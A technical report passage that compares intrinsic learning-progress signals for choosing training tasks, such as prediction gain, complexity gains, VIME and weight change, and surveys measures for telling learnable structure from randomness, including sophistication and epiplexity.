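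5. Update the task's score with an algorithm called Exp3.S.

If there are N tasks and task k has the score w(k), its probability is

π(k) = (1 − ε) × e^w(k) / (sum of e^w(j) over all tasks j) + ε/N

With ε set to 0.05, as in the paper, the learner picks a task uniformly at random 5% of the time, so it keeps sampling tasks that look unpromising. After a reward r on task k, the algorithm adds ηr/π(k) to that task's score, with η set to 0.001. Dividing by π(k), the task's probability, compensates for how rarely the learner sees rewards from tasks it seldom picks. The maximum reward of 1 raises the score by 0.1 if the task had a probability of 1%, but only by 0.002 if it had a probability of 50%.

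The older algorithm Exp3 is designed to do nearly as well as always choosing the single task that was best over the whole run. That is the wrong target for a learner that should move on once it masters a task. Exp3.S therefore mixes a little of the other tasks' weight into each task's weight after every round, so a task with a poor record can recover quickly when it becomes useful.

The rescaling is useful because the size of the raw signals differs between measures and changes during training, but it discards the absolute size of the gains. Once progress has stopped on every task, the percentiles eventually reflect only the leftover variation. Even the small difference between 0.008α and 0.003α (the gains on the fair coin and on a fully learned 90/10 coin, with batches of 32) can then span much of the rescaled range, so a bias that mattered little early in training could determine the syllabus.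 Glover and Hokamp (2019), in *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning*, used the same algorithm with prediction gain and found it no better than random choice on their tasks.

### Paying for information in the weights

Computing a complexity-driven signal requires a measure of how much information the weights hold. The minimum description length principle provides one, because it minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. The model's share is awkward to compute for a neural network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the weights have to be rounded to some precision before they are encoded, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms.

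Graves and others avoid the rounding by giving each weight a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation that both change in training, instead of a single value. These curves together form the *posterior*, P. A second set of curves, the *prior* Q, represents what sender and receiver agree on in advance. The network draws actual weights from P for each training example, and training minimises

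KL(P ‖ Q) + expected log loss on all the training data

The model's complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q). Yang and colleagues explain why it counts as a code length. A sender who transmits weights drawn at random from P must encode their exact values, but the receiver can work out which random bits were used in the draw, so those bits can carry another message without lengthening the code. Subtracting them from the length of the code leaves, on average, KL(P ‖ Q).

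For a single weight with posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cost in nats is

(μ² + σ² − 1)/2 − ln σ

A weight that stays at the prior adds no complexity. To predict the 90/10 coin, the one-weight predictor needs a μ of about 2.2, and with σ at 0.3 this adds 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits, of complexity. Each toss then takes about half a bit less to encode, so after nine tosses the total reduction exceeds the added complexity. On a fair coin, no value of the weight reduces the expected loss below 1 bit per toss, so any added complexity is never offset.

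Training handles one example at a time, so each example's share of the complexity cost is KL(P ‖ Q)/S, where S is the number of examples. Some of the tasks in the 2017 paper generated new examples without end, which leaves S undefined. Strictly, S should then be the number of examples generated so far, but Graves and colleagues set it to a large constant close to the number they expected to use, such as 169 million for one group of tasks.

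### Three complexity gains

*Variational complexity gain* is the change in this cost after one training step:

KL(P′ ‖ Q′) − KL(P ‖ Q)

The prior has a prime too because the step adjusts it along with the posterior.

*Gradient variational complexity gain* estimates the same change from slopes. It is the rate at which complexity rises when the weights move in the direction that reduces the loss on the current example:

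−∇KL(P ‖ Q) · ∇(expected log loss on x)

The published definition omits the minus sign that appears in the approximation it comes from. Without that sign, the signal would reward a fall in complexity. Graves and colleagues expected this approximation to be more accurate than the one for prediction gain, because complexity curves less than the loss does.

Training with bell curves tends to slow learning, so they also wanted a signal for ordinary networks. Many of these train with an L2 penalty, which adds a small multiple of ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. This penalty can serve as an upper bound on the model's description length. *L2 gain* is the change in ‖θ‖² after a step, ‖θ′‖² − ‖θ‖², and it also has a gradient version.

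Each complexity gain is the difference between two successive values of the same quantity, so the gains over a whole run add up to the final complexity minus the initial complexity. If complexity levels off, the total reward does too. This is an advantage over prediction gains, which don't cancel in this way because every step uses a new sample. A predictor can therefore keep receiving a reward of 0.25α per toss from a fair coin it has fully learned. The advantage of complexity gains is weaker with several tasks, since one task can keep raising the complexity while another keeps lowering it.

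### Distance from the prior, or any movement at all

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, had already rewarded exploring agents with a closely related quantity. VIME stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration. The agent's world model is a network whose weights are bell curves, and after each observation the agent receives its ordinary reward plus a multiple of

KL(P′ ‖ P)

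This signal is the divergence of the new posterior from the old one, which approximates information gain. It measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved in any direction, whereas complexity gain depends on whether they have moved further from the prior.

Suppose a weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean moves from 0 to 1 as the agent learns an apparent regularity, then back to 0 when the regularity turns out to be false. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first move raises the complexity by 0.5 nats and the second lowers it by 0.5, so the net change is zero. VIME's reward is 50 nats for each move. An agent that corrects a mistaken belief has learned something, and only VIME rewards it for this. But VIME also gives a positive reward for every move of a weight that only shifts back and forth in response to noise.

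How much noisy gradients affect the reward depends on how sure the network is of its weights. Computing the new posterior exactly is impractical, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it with one step that takes account of curvature. The reward is then roughly half the squared step size times a weighted sum of squared gradients, and the weighting for the mean of each bell curve is σ². The reward therefore resembles gradient prediction gain, except that weights the network is already sure of count for little. As the agent sees more of a noisy source, σ should shrink and the reward should fade, even though the gradients remain large. VIME then divides the reward by a typical recent value of the divergence, which restores the scale as the rewards shrink and, as with the bandit's percentiles, leaves only relative differences.

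The same paper connects VIME to Schmidhuber's reward for compression. If the bell curves matched the true posterior exactly, the number of bits the new model saves would equal the divergence in the opposite direction, from the old beliefs to the new. The choice of direction made no significant difference in the experiments. Graves and colleagues left open whether VIME's signal or their own is better.

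### Can complexity grow on noise?

Complexity should rise mainly on structured data, but this expectation depends on training with a penalty for complexity. Graves and colleagues found L2 gain unreliable in networks trained without such a penalty. They wrote that this was presumably because nothing pushes such a network to become simpler when the data is uninformative.

A network that sees the same noise many times can also memorise it. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a small network to sort 55,000 images of handwritten digits into two classes, and another of the same kind on labels chosen by coin flips. Both fitted their training labels almost perfectly, though the random labels took 120 passes through the data instead of 20. The researchers then measured each network's complexity by fitting bell curves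 to its weights and computing their divergence from a prior centred on the random starting weights. The divergence was 5,144 nats for the true labels and 201,131 nats, or 39 times as much, for the random labels, although the network trained on those had learned nothing general.

The minimum description length principle would rule out such a solution. The 55,000 random labels contain only about 38,000 nats, so describing the weights takes over five times as many nats as they could save. But training does not always find the solution with the shorter description. The procedure for fitting the bell curves already penalised divergence, and Dziugaite and Roy noted that ideally it would have stopped fitting the random labels and driven the divergence almost to zero. But it started from weights that had memorised the labels, and the resulting network still got about 89% of them right.

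A suitable penalty during training can work much better. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) added β times the information in the weights to the loss of an image classifier. As the paper's theory predicted, there was a sharp change near β = 1, where the network went from memorising random labels to not fitting them as β increased. The threshold makes sense in terms of code lengths, because storing a random label in the weights takes at least as much information as it saves. The information needed to fit random labels also grew in proportion to their number, while for real labels it levelled off.

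Training with β = 1 follows the minimum description length principle only if S counts distinct examples. If the network sees each example ten times and S counts every showing, memorising one bit adds one bit to the penalty but removes ten from the total loss on the data, so the penalty is ten times too weak.

Language models can store a lot of noise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers on sequences of uniformly random tokens. The models stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, none of which would help it predict a new sequence. A complexity signal could therefore keep rewarding a repeated file of random text for a long time if nothing penalised growth in complexity.

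A model can learn something even from noise that never repeats. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize? (2026)* trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Each random sequence in these tests contains 704 bits, but one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 1,068 bits on average to encode it, because it gave higher probability to sequences more like ordinary text. After training on other random sequences, it needed about 840 bits, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens. Self prediction gain would reward this improvement, since it appears on fresh samples, but the improvement ends once the model has learned to predict uniformly random tokens.

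The information gained over a whole training run can also be measured on either old or fresh data. Yang and colleagues add up the network's loss on each new block of examples just before it trains on that block, then subtract the finished network's loss on the same examples. They call the result *prequential regret*. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts from almost the same sum but subtracts the finished network's loss on an equal number of fresh examples.

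Suppose a network memorises 10,000 random binary labels. Its loss was 1 bit per label when it first saw them, or 10,000 bits in total, and its final loss on them is close to zero, so the regret is about 10,000 bits. If the network still predicts new labels at 50/50, its loss on those is also 1 bit per label, and the excess description length is zero. The excess description length can be negative if memorising has made the network overconfident on new examples.

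Yang and colleagues tested 540 image classifiers and found that those with higher regret tended to have a larger gap between training error and test error, with a correlation of 0.92. This is compatible with the argument for complexity gain, because that argument compares different data for one penalised network, while Yang and colleagues compared networks with different settings on similar data. But it means that a rise in complexity alone can't show that a network has found structure. Excess description length is better evidence of that, but it requires fresh data and a finished network, so it can only score a dataset after a run and can't be used to choose batches during training.

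## What did the n-gram experiment show, and what would a cleaner test need?

Graves and colleagues tried their signals on three sets of tasks. The first set used artificial text, ranging from gibberish to near-English, to address the question of structure and noise directly.

An *n-gram model* predicts the next character from the few characters before it, using counts of which combinations occurred in a training text. For rare combinations, the Kneser-Ney method falls back on the statistics of shorter ones. The researchers fitted eleven such models to the King James Bible, one for each maximum depth n from 0 to 10, and had each generate a million characters. The 0-gram model uses no context, so its output is a jumble of characters. As the depth increases, common letter pairs appear in the output, then words, then phrases.

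The learner was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. For each batch, the bandit algorithm chose one of the eleven sources and drew 32 sequences of 150 characters from it. The network read the first 50 characters of each sequence as context and was trained to predict the other 100. The researchers ran the experiment ten times for each signal, with different starting weights.

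The text gains linguistic structure as n rises, and its entropy falls almost steadily. Graves and colleagues reasoned that a learner guided by a progress signal should move to high-n text if progress is greater on interesting data than on data that is merely hard to predict.

With L2 gain, its gradient version and gradient variational complexity gain, the learners passed quickly through the shallower sources and then concentrated on the 10-gram source. With variational complexity gain, they followed a similar path but showed a much weaker preference, presumably because the signal was noisier. Learners using the loss-driven signals tended to begin with low n and also moved towards high n, but more slowly and less decisively. The researchers found the clear preference under the complexity signals striking, because people can hardly tell apart the output of models deeper than about 6-gram. Oddly,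 learners guided by gradient variational complexity gain seemed to return to the 0-gram source later in training.

A learner that sought the highest prediction error should have ended up choosing the 0-gram source, so the experiment is some evidence that the new signals behave differently from raw error. It does not show that the learners' choices helped them. The researchers themselves say the curriculum was unnecessary, because the most efficient way to learn the 10-gram source is to train on it directly.

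### Low loss leads to the same place

Always choosing the source with the lowest loss is a bad rule, because it would keep a robot sitting with its eyes closed. Yet in this experiment, that rule would also lead the learner to the 10-gram source once the network had learned a little about each source.

An untrained network gives roughly equal probability to every character, so its loss starts at about the same value on all eleven sources. The source with the lowest entropy therefore has the most reducible loss. A preference for the 10-gram source could be due to either its low entropy or its reducible loss, and the experiment can't show which.

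The differences in entropy are large. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, fitted the same kind of model to *War and Peace* and measured its loss on held-out parts of the novel. The loss was 2.40 nats per character with one character of context, 1.52 with three, 1.23 with five and 1.19 with seven. Longer contexts, up to 20 characters, brought no further improvement.

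A 10-gram source probably differs from a 7-gram source partly in containing longer quotations. Many ten-character strings in a book occur only once, so a model of that depth often has only one possible continuation and copies the original. The entropy of its output can then keep falling without the model getting any better at predicting new text. Some of the preference for the deepest source may therefore come from passages that are easy to memorise rather than from a richer grammar.

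### Why some learners began with short contexts

The early preference for low n fits later findings on the order in which networks learn statistics. Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM during training with small networks that received only the last one, two, three or four characters. The LSTM's predictions first resembled those of the one-character network, then those of the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn.

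Other kinds of network learn in a similar order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that LSTMs and two kinds of transformer matched the frequencies of single words first and then those of word pairs. The first phase was most pronounced in the LSTMs. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen examined 1,418 snapshots of models from three families, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In all of them, agreement with n-gram predictions peaked first for single words and later for longer sequences, up to five words, the longest the study tested.

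Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, offer a reason why networks might learn simpler statistics first. They write a network's expected loss as a sum of terms called a Taylor series. The first terms depend on the average of each input, the next on how pairs of inputs vary together, and so on. The term of order k is divided by k factorial, so at the start of training the higher orders should contribute little to the loss, and gradient descent should reduce it most by learning the lower ones. They also prove that for text these statistics are equivalent to n-gram frequencies. They present the series as motivation for their experiments, since it doesn't prove that every network must learn in this order.

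This order explains why the 10-gram source had no advantage at first. While a network has learned only how common each character is, its expected loss is the same on any two sources with the same character frequencies. Better estimates of those frequencies therefore lower its loss by as much on a shallow source as on the 10-gram source. The extra structure in the 10-gram source can't produce progress until the network starts to use context.

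It doesn't explain why low n came out ahead of high n instead of level with it. Graves and colleagues say only that they would expect simpler data to make early learning more efficient.

The same research suggests an explanation for the late return to the 0-gram source. Belrose and colleagues took Pythia language models trained on real text and tested them on sequences generated from single-token frequencies alone. The loss on these sequences was lowest after 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,000 because the models had learned to predict structure that the sequences lacked. Later the loss fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer a sequence's statistics from its earlier tokens. A network trained mostly on 10-gram text might likewise have become worse at predicting 0-gram text, and so could improve on it again.

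Memorisation is another possible explanation, because storing random text raises a network's complexity. The published curves cover 200 million input steps, enough to go through all eleven million characters at least 18 times. The published results do not settle which explanation is right.

Networks do not always learn short contexts first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes transformers trained on an artificial grammar whose word categories were nested inside larger ones. The models learned the broad categories before the narrow ones, and early in training they predicted sequences that followed the broad pattern but never occurred in their data. Very local dependencies were not among the first things they learned. Anyone building a test from artificial sources should therefore measure the order in which a network learns them,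 because context depth alone may not predict it.

### Tasks without noise

The other two sets of tasks were closer to what a curriculum is for. In *repeat copy*, the network reads a sequence of random bit vectors and must output it a given number of times. The sequence length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, which made 169 tasks. The target was the hardest task, a sequence of length 13 repeated 13 times. A network that trained only on the target learned nothing, so the curriculum was essential.

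*bAbI* is a set of 20 artificial reading-comprehension tasks, such as finding a path between two places or combining three facts from a story. Graves and colleagues counted a task as completed when the network got fewer than 5% of its questions wrong. LSTMs do badly on these tasks when they have few examples, so the researchers generated a million stories for each task to prevent overfitting from affecting the comparison.

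The n-gram experiment compared each signal with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same probability throughout training. The table shows the main results. The two variational signals need networks whose weights are normal distributions rather than single numbers, so their baseline was uniform sampling with the same kind of network.

| Signal | N-gram sources | Repeat copy | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
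| Prediction gain | slowly towards high n | somewhat faster than uniform | clearly better than uniform |
| Self prediction gain | slowly towards high n | somewhat faster than uniform | better than uniform, by a smaller margin |
| L2 gain | quickly to the 10-gram | much worse than uniform | no better than uniform |
| Variational complexity gain | weakly towards the 10-gram | syllabus stayed close to uniform | poor |
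| Gradient variational complexity gain | quickly to the 10-gram, later back to the 0-gram | about twice as fast as uniform | faster at first, then slightly worse |

On repeat copy, gradient variational complexity gain succeeded because it produced a syllabus that nobody had designed. The learner concentrated first on short sequences with many repeats and then on long sequences with few, so it practised the two kinds of difficulty separately. Its loss also fell on many tasks that it rarely visited. On bAbI, the learners guided by prediction gain worked intensively on path finding, one of the hardest kinds of problem, until they had solved it. They also took the problems with one, two and three supporting facts in that order, although the set-up didn't specify it.

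L2 gain was decisive on the n-gram sources but failed on repeat copy. Graves and colleagues concluded that growth in the squared weights does not reliably measure growth in complexity. The one-weight predictor shows a possible reason. Raising its probability of heads from 90% to 99% increases the weight from 2.2 to 4.6 and its square from 4.8 to 21. Squared weights therefore grow with the network's confidence, even when the pattern it predicts is simple.

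The four binary sources illustrate the problem. If each entry in the learner's table were a weight of this kind, learning the noisy XOR would bring the sum of squares to about 19. The source of all ones would pass that figure with a single weight once the learner gave a 98.8% probability to the next symbol being 1, unless the penalty on large weights stopped it first. A learner guided by L2 gain could therefore come to prefer the trivial source. The n-gram sources would not reveal this fault, because confidence and structure rise together in them.

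The researchers also blamed the gradient approximations for the poor results of gradient prediction gain and the gradient version of L2 gain. Both did even worse than L2 gain on repeat copy. But the approximations can't be the whole explanation, because the best signal on the same tasks was also a gradient approximation.

In ordinary training, prediction gain was the most consistent signal despite its bias towards noise, partly because repeat copy and bAbI included no unlearnable tasks for it to favour. In repeat copy the input is random, but the network has to predict only the output, which the input determines completely. A bAbI story likewise contains what the network needs to answer the questions. The bias grows with the variance of the gradient, which vanishes as the network masters a task without noise, because every gradient goes to zero. Only the n-gram sources contained lasting noise,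 and there prediction gain was slow and uncertain. Bias can't be the only cause, because the unbiased self prediction gain showed the same pattern.

### The strength of uniform sampling

Graves and colleagues described uniform sampling as a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suggest this is because the tasks a network is learning fastest dominate its gradients, so training concentrates on them even when sampling is uniform. If so, a progress signal mainly saves the time that uniform sampling spends on the other tasks.

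Glover and Hokamp reached a similar conclusion with BERT, a pretrained language model, on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Uniform sampling scored an average of 79.1 over three runs, and the bandit with prediction gain scored 78.9. In their early experiments, maximising prediction gain was not reliably associated with lower final loss.

They did better with a different reward. The reward for a task was zero unless its loss had fallen since the last batch from that task. If it had, the reward increased with the current loss. They used the record of a uniform run to estimate which fixed mixture of tasks would receive the most reward, and that mixture scored 80.5. The reward combines prediction error with a simple check for progress, but the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect, because the method for choosing tasks also changed.

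### Separating structure from entropy

A cleaner test needs a set of sources from which low loss, high loss and learnable structure would each select different ones. The binary sources from the start of the report would work, with two additions.

| Source | Lowest possible loss, in bits | What there is to learn |
|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0 | a constant |
| Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | 0.469 | one frequency |
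| XOR of the last two bits, flipped 10% of the time | 0.469 | a rule |
| XOR of the last two bits, flipped 30% of the time | 0.881 | the same rule, under more noise |
| Fair coin | 1 | nothing |

A learner that seeks low loss would settle on the constant, which is easy and has almost no structure, and one that seeks high loss would settle on the fair coin. The most useful comparison is between the biased coin and the XOR source with 10% flips. They have the same entropy, so entropy can't explain a consistent preference for one of them. A network can match the biased coin by adjusting a single output weight, but to learn XOR it must combine two inputs in a way that no weighted sum can. The noisier XOR source is both hard and structured, with a higher final loss than the biased coin but more to learn. The n-gram experiment had neither a predictable, trivial source nor a richly structured one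 with high entropy.

A cleaner test should also use sources that have little in common. A network that trains on 10-gram text learns the letter frequencies and common letter pairs of the shallower sources too, so its loss drops even on sources it isn't training on. The test should include uniform sampling, a learner that selects the data with the lowest loss, and one that selects the data with the highest loss. Of these three baselines, Graves and colleagues included only uniform sampling.

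### Constants, distractors and drifters

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, built a test with some of these properties at the University of Alberta. It uses single numbers instead of sequences. At each step, an agent picks one of several targets and observes a number from it. Each target has its own learner, whose only weight is an estimate of the target's current average. The learner moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new number:

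new estimate = old estimate + α × (number − old estimate)

The simplest version has four targets. One is a constant, and two are *distractors*, which produce noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The fourth is a *drifter*, whose value takes a random step with variance 0.1 at every moment, whether or not the agent is watching. The agent should learn the constant almost at once and leave the distractors once it has averaged out their noise. After that, it should spend most of its time on the drifter, where there is always something new to learn.

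Raw error is a poor guide in this test because the best target, the drifter, has neither the lowest nor the highest error. An agent that follows the drifter closely has a typical error of about 0.3 on it, compared with 0 on the constant and 1 on the distractors.

Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards in more than 50,000 combinations of settings, with 200 runs of each. They first gave every learner a fixed α. As expected, an agent rewarded for squared error chose the distractors. So did an agent rewarded for the size of the change in the estimate, which they call *weight change*. With a fixed α, this change is α times the error, and the estimate for a distractor keeps changing.

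Rewards for improvement did little better. Rewarding the drop in error from one observation to the next led to nearly uniform choices. The experiment also tested the absolute value of a measure that Oudeyer and colleagues had used, the difference between two averages of past errors. This worked with only one of the pairs of window settings tried, and only when the learners adapted slowly. Several rewards based on smoothed errors, or on how much the estimate itself varied, did lead the agent to the drifter, but only with well-chosen settings.

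The researchers then replaced the fixed α with Autostep, which adjusts α separately for each target. Autostep lowers α when successive errors keep changing sign, which suggests the learner is fitting noise. It keeps α high when the errors tend to have the same sign, which suggests the estimate is lagging behind the target. α shrinks on the distractors until the estimate barely moves, but stays high on the drifter. Linke and colleagues call learners that regulate themselves this way *introspective*. They report similar results with other methods, including RMSProp, which Graves and colleagues used to train their networks.

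With Autostep, the overall error fell by about half, and weight change went from one of the worse rewards to the best, with an average error of 0.108. Two other rewards came close, at 0.109 and 0.110. Rewarding the absolute change in average error led to nearly uniform choices under every window setting and an average error of 0.124, while rewarding squared error gave 0.292.

A harder version with eight targets showed clearer differences between the rewards. One target's value occasionally jumped by about 10 and then stayed put. Weight change again gave the lowest error and clearly beat uniform choice. When rewarded by an approximation to Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a learner's beliefs move, the agent chose the jumping target almost every time and did worse than with uniform choice. The researchers think this happened because their approximation assumed a bell-shaped distribution,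 which the jumps did not follow.

The drifter shows a limit of learning progress itself. A learner that follows the drifter well has a steady loss, because each correction only makes up for the drifter's latest movement. Its measured progress therefore averages zero, even though it would quickly fall behind if it stopped learning. Weight change rewards the amount of learning whether or not the loss falls.

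Prediction gain, as Graves and colleagues use the term, was not among the 14 rewards, but we can calculate it for these learners. If the error on a number is δ before training, it is (1 − α)δ afterwards, so the squared error falls by (2α − α²)δ². With a fixed α, prediction gain is squared error multiplied by a constant, and an agent rewarded with it would choose the distractors. With Autostep, α on the distractors shrinks towards zero, and the gain shrinks with it. Prediction gain can therefore fail or work depending on how the learner responds to noise. Linke and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on better learners and keep the rewards simple.

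That advice rests on learners that have one weight each, share nothing they learn, and have no rule to discover. Tracking the drifter, which keeps changing, is a different problem from finding a hidden regularity that stays the same. A test of structure needs sources with rules, such as *probabilistic finite-state automata*. Such an automaton moves between a fixed set of states and emits symbols with known probabilities, so a researcher can calculate the entropy of its output instead of estimating it from a loss curve.

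Two studies show how such a test could work. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) describes 2,100 randomly generated automata and 15,000 recurrent networks and transformers trained on their output. The researchers scored each network by the estimated divergence between its probabilities and the automaton's, which is the reducible loss that remains. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) controls for the automata's overall entropy, so it can compare sources that are equally unpredictable overall but differ in how much the most recent symbols reveal about the next one. Both studies measured how well networks learn the sources they are given, but a test of progress signals would have to let the network choose among sources.

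## Can learnable structure be told apart from randomness?

A researcher who builds an automaton can calculate how random its output is, but this can't always be done for data of unknown origin, because no test can separate pattern from noise in every case.

Such a test would have to compute something like *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Data counts as random if no program much shorter than the data can print it. Most possible strings are random in this sense because there are too few short programs to print them all. Finzi and colleagues use this counting argument to show that the chance that a program can print a string of fair coin flips and be at least ten bits shorter than it is under one in a thousand.

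No program can compute, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A searcher could run all the short programs in parallel, and if one printed the data, that would reveal a pattern. But other programs would still be running, and no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. The shortest length found so far can only decrease, and the searcher cannot tell whether it has reached the minimum.

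The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string is more complex than that, although almost all long strings are. So a learner that finds no pattern in a megabyte of data can't prove that there is none.

### Structure for an observer with unlimited time

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for coin flips, so it would not measure structure even if we could compute it. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts a 1974 talk in Tallinn in which Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide this complexity into two parts. The first part of the description specifies a model, which is a finite set of strings that includes the data, and the second picks the data out of that set. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines Kolmogorov's *structure function*, which gives the size of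 the smallest such set for each limit on the length of the first part.

We can describe a 10,000-bit string from the noisy XOR source in the four-source example by specifying a set of strings and then picking one out. The set of all 10,000-bit strings takes only a few bits to specify, but picking one out takes 10,000. The set of strings that break the XOR rule about 1,000 times takes perhaps 30 more bits to specify, but picking one out takes only about 4,700. A longer description of the set could list some of the places where the rule fails, but each extra bit would save at most one bit in picking out the string. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* treats these longer descriptions as models of the noise.

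In a two-part description of data, the *sophistication* is the length of the shortest first part that keeps the total length close to the minimum. It is about 30 bits for the noisy XOR and almost zero for coin flips, so in principle it separates structure from noise.

Sophistication has serious problems in practice. The structure function is as uncomputable as Kolmogorov complexity, though *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes that an algorithm can keep finding better upper bounds on it. For two variants of sophistication, *m-sophistication* (2010) proves that even this kind of one-sided approximation is impossible, no matter whether a very large error is allowed. Sophistication also depends heavily on what "close to the minimum" means. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that loosening the requirement by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the string's length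 can reduce sophistication from nearly the full length to nearly nothing. By Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove that any particular string is highly sophisticated, although such strings exist.

Two other early measures are meant to capture structure. *Logical depth*, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, counts the steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print the data. A run of ones and a run of coin flips are both shallow, because a simple loop quickly prints the first and a program that contains the flips quickly prints the second. *Excess entropy*, which several physicists introduced in the 1980s, starts from the entropy of the next symbol at each context length, subtracts the value that this entropy approaches as the context grows, and sums the differences. For the noisy XOR, the entropy is 1 bit with no context, 1 bit with one preceding bit and 0.469 bits with two or more.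 The first two values each exceed the final one by 0.531 bits, so the excess entropy is 1.06 bits. It is zero for the fair coin and the source of all ones.

All these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, to whom many things that look complicated are simple.

### Random to anyone without the key

The *pseudorandom generator* in the four-source example is the clearest case. It is a short, fast program that stretches a secret seed, or key, into a much longer string. It is secure if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage over chance at telling its output from a random string. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no efficient predictor can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance. The machine learning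 library JAX produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. In Shannon's theory the output contains at most 256 bits of information, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed until one reproduced the first few hundred bits, then predict the rest perfectly. For any real learner without the seed, the loss stays at 1 bit per symbol.

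Limiting the running time of the program that prints the data does not solve this problem. The generator is fast enough to meet the limit, so the data still counts as simple. The difficult part is finding the seed, and the limit does not apply to that search.

Finzi and colleagues also show that sophistication no longer distinguishes between strings if we add a time limit. The usual definition requires the model to halt on every input, which rules out a universal interpreter (a program that runs any other program) because some programs never stop. But an interpreter with a timer always halts, so it can serve as the model for every string. Everything specific to the string then moves into the second part of the description, and every string has the same tiny sophistication.

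### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring a source of datasets instead of a single string. Their models are programs that can do two things within T steps: give the probability of any possible dataset, and generate a sample. Let X be a dataset drawn at random from the source, and |P| the length of program P in bits. The best program for a time limit T is the one with the smallest value of

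|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

This is the total from the minimum description length principle, with a time limit on the model. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X). That program's average log loss on the whole dataset is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X).

For coin flips, it is hard to improve on a tiny program that gives every string the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero and entropy is close to the number of flips. For a source that produces either 010101… or 101010…, epiplexity and entropy are both close to zero. Epiplexity is high only when a long program shortens the encoding of the data by more bits than it takes to describe the program.

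The averaging over X matters for pseudorandom data. If X were one fixed string, a program could store its 256-bit seed and predict everything, but no program can store the seed of a dataset that is still to be drawn. If no efficient test has an advantage greater than ε over chance, the theorem for n bits of generator output is

n − 2 − nε < H(X) ≤ n + c and S(X) ≤ c + nε

Here c is a small constant, and T can be any fixed power of the input length. Pseudorandom output therefore has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

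If a fast model P could encode the generator's output in fewer than n bits, it could help test whether a string came from the generator or from coin flips. For a given t, a string passes the test if P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings pass, and coin flips pass with a chance of at most 2^−t. The output of a secure generator can pass only ε more often than that. Summing these chances for every t from 1 to n shows that P's average loss is at least about n − 1 − nε bits. The trivial program that predicts 50/50 throughout has a combined program length and loss of only n + c bits, so the program that minimizes this total can't be much longer than a constant.

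The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and secure generators can't exist without them. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Cryptographers accept the assumption because many candidate functions have resisted every known attack.

The theory proves less about structure than about randomness. Under the same assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is only about 40, and the proof doesn't identify any such source. The claim that real text or images contain a lot of structure therefore depends on measurements.

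### Two ways to estimate it

Searching through all programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues search only through neural networks. They measure how much a network has learned by counting the bits needed to describe its training process. Counting the bits in its weights would overstate the amount, since a network trained on only three sentences can still have a billion parameters.

The first estimate needs only a loss curve. It approximates the model's length by the area between the curve and the final loss on a plot of loss against training data. Yang and colleagues computed this area, called the prequential regret, for image classifiers. The estimate doesn't require the irreducible loss, which is a considerable advantage. The researchers train networks of many sizes for different amounts of time, and for each computing budget they pick the network with the smallest sum of model length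 and loss on test data.

The area depends on when the loss falls as well as how far. A fall of half a bit after 40 symbols adds 20 to the area, while the same fall after a million symbols adds 500,000. A learning-progress signal would give both falls the same total reward.

This estimate is only a heuristic. Encoding the data while training gives a valid description of the data and the network together, but subtracting the bits for the data doesn't leave a valid description of the network. Both numbers are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds may not be an upper bound. A program of the estimated length is also not guaranteed to run within the time limit.

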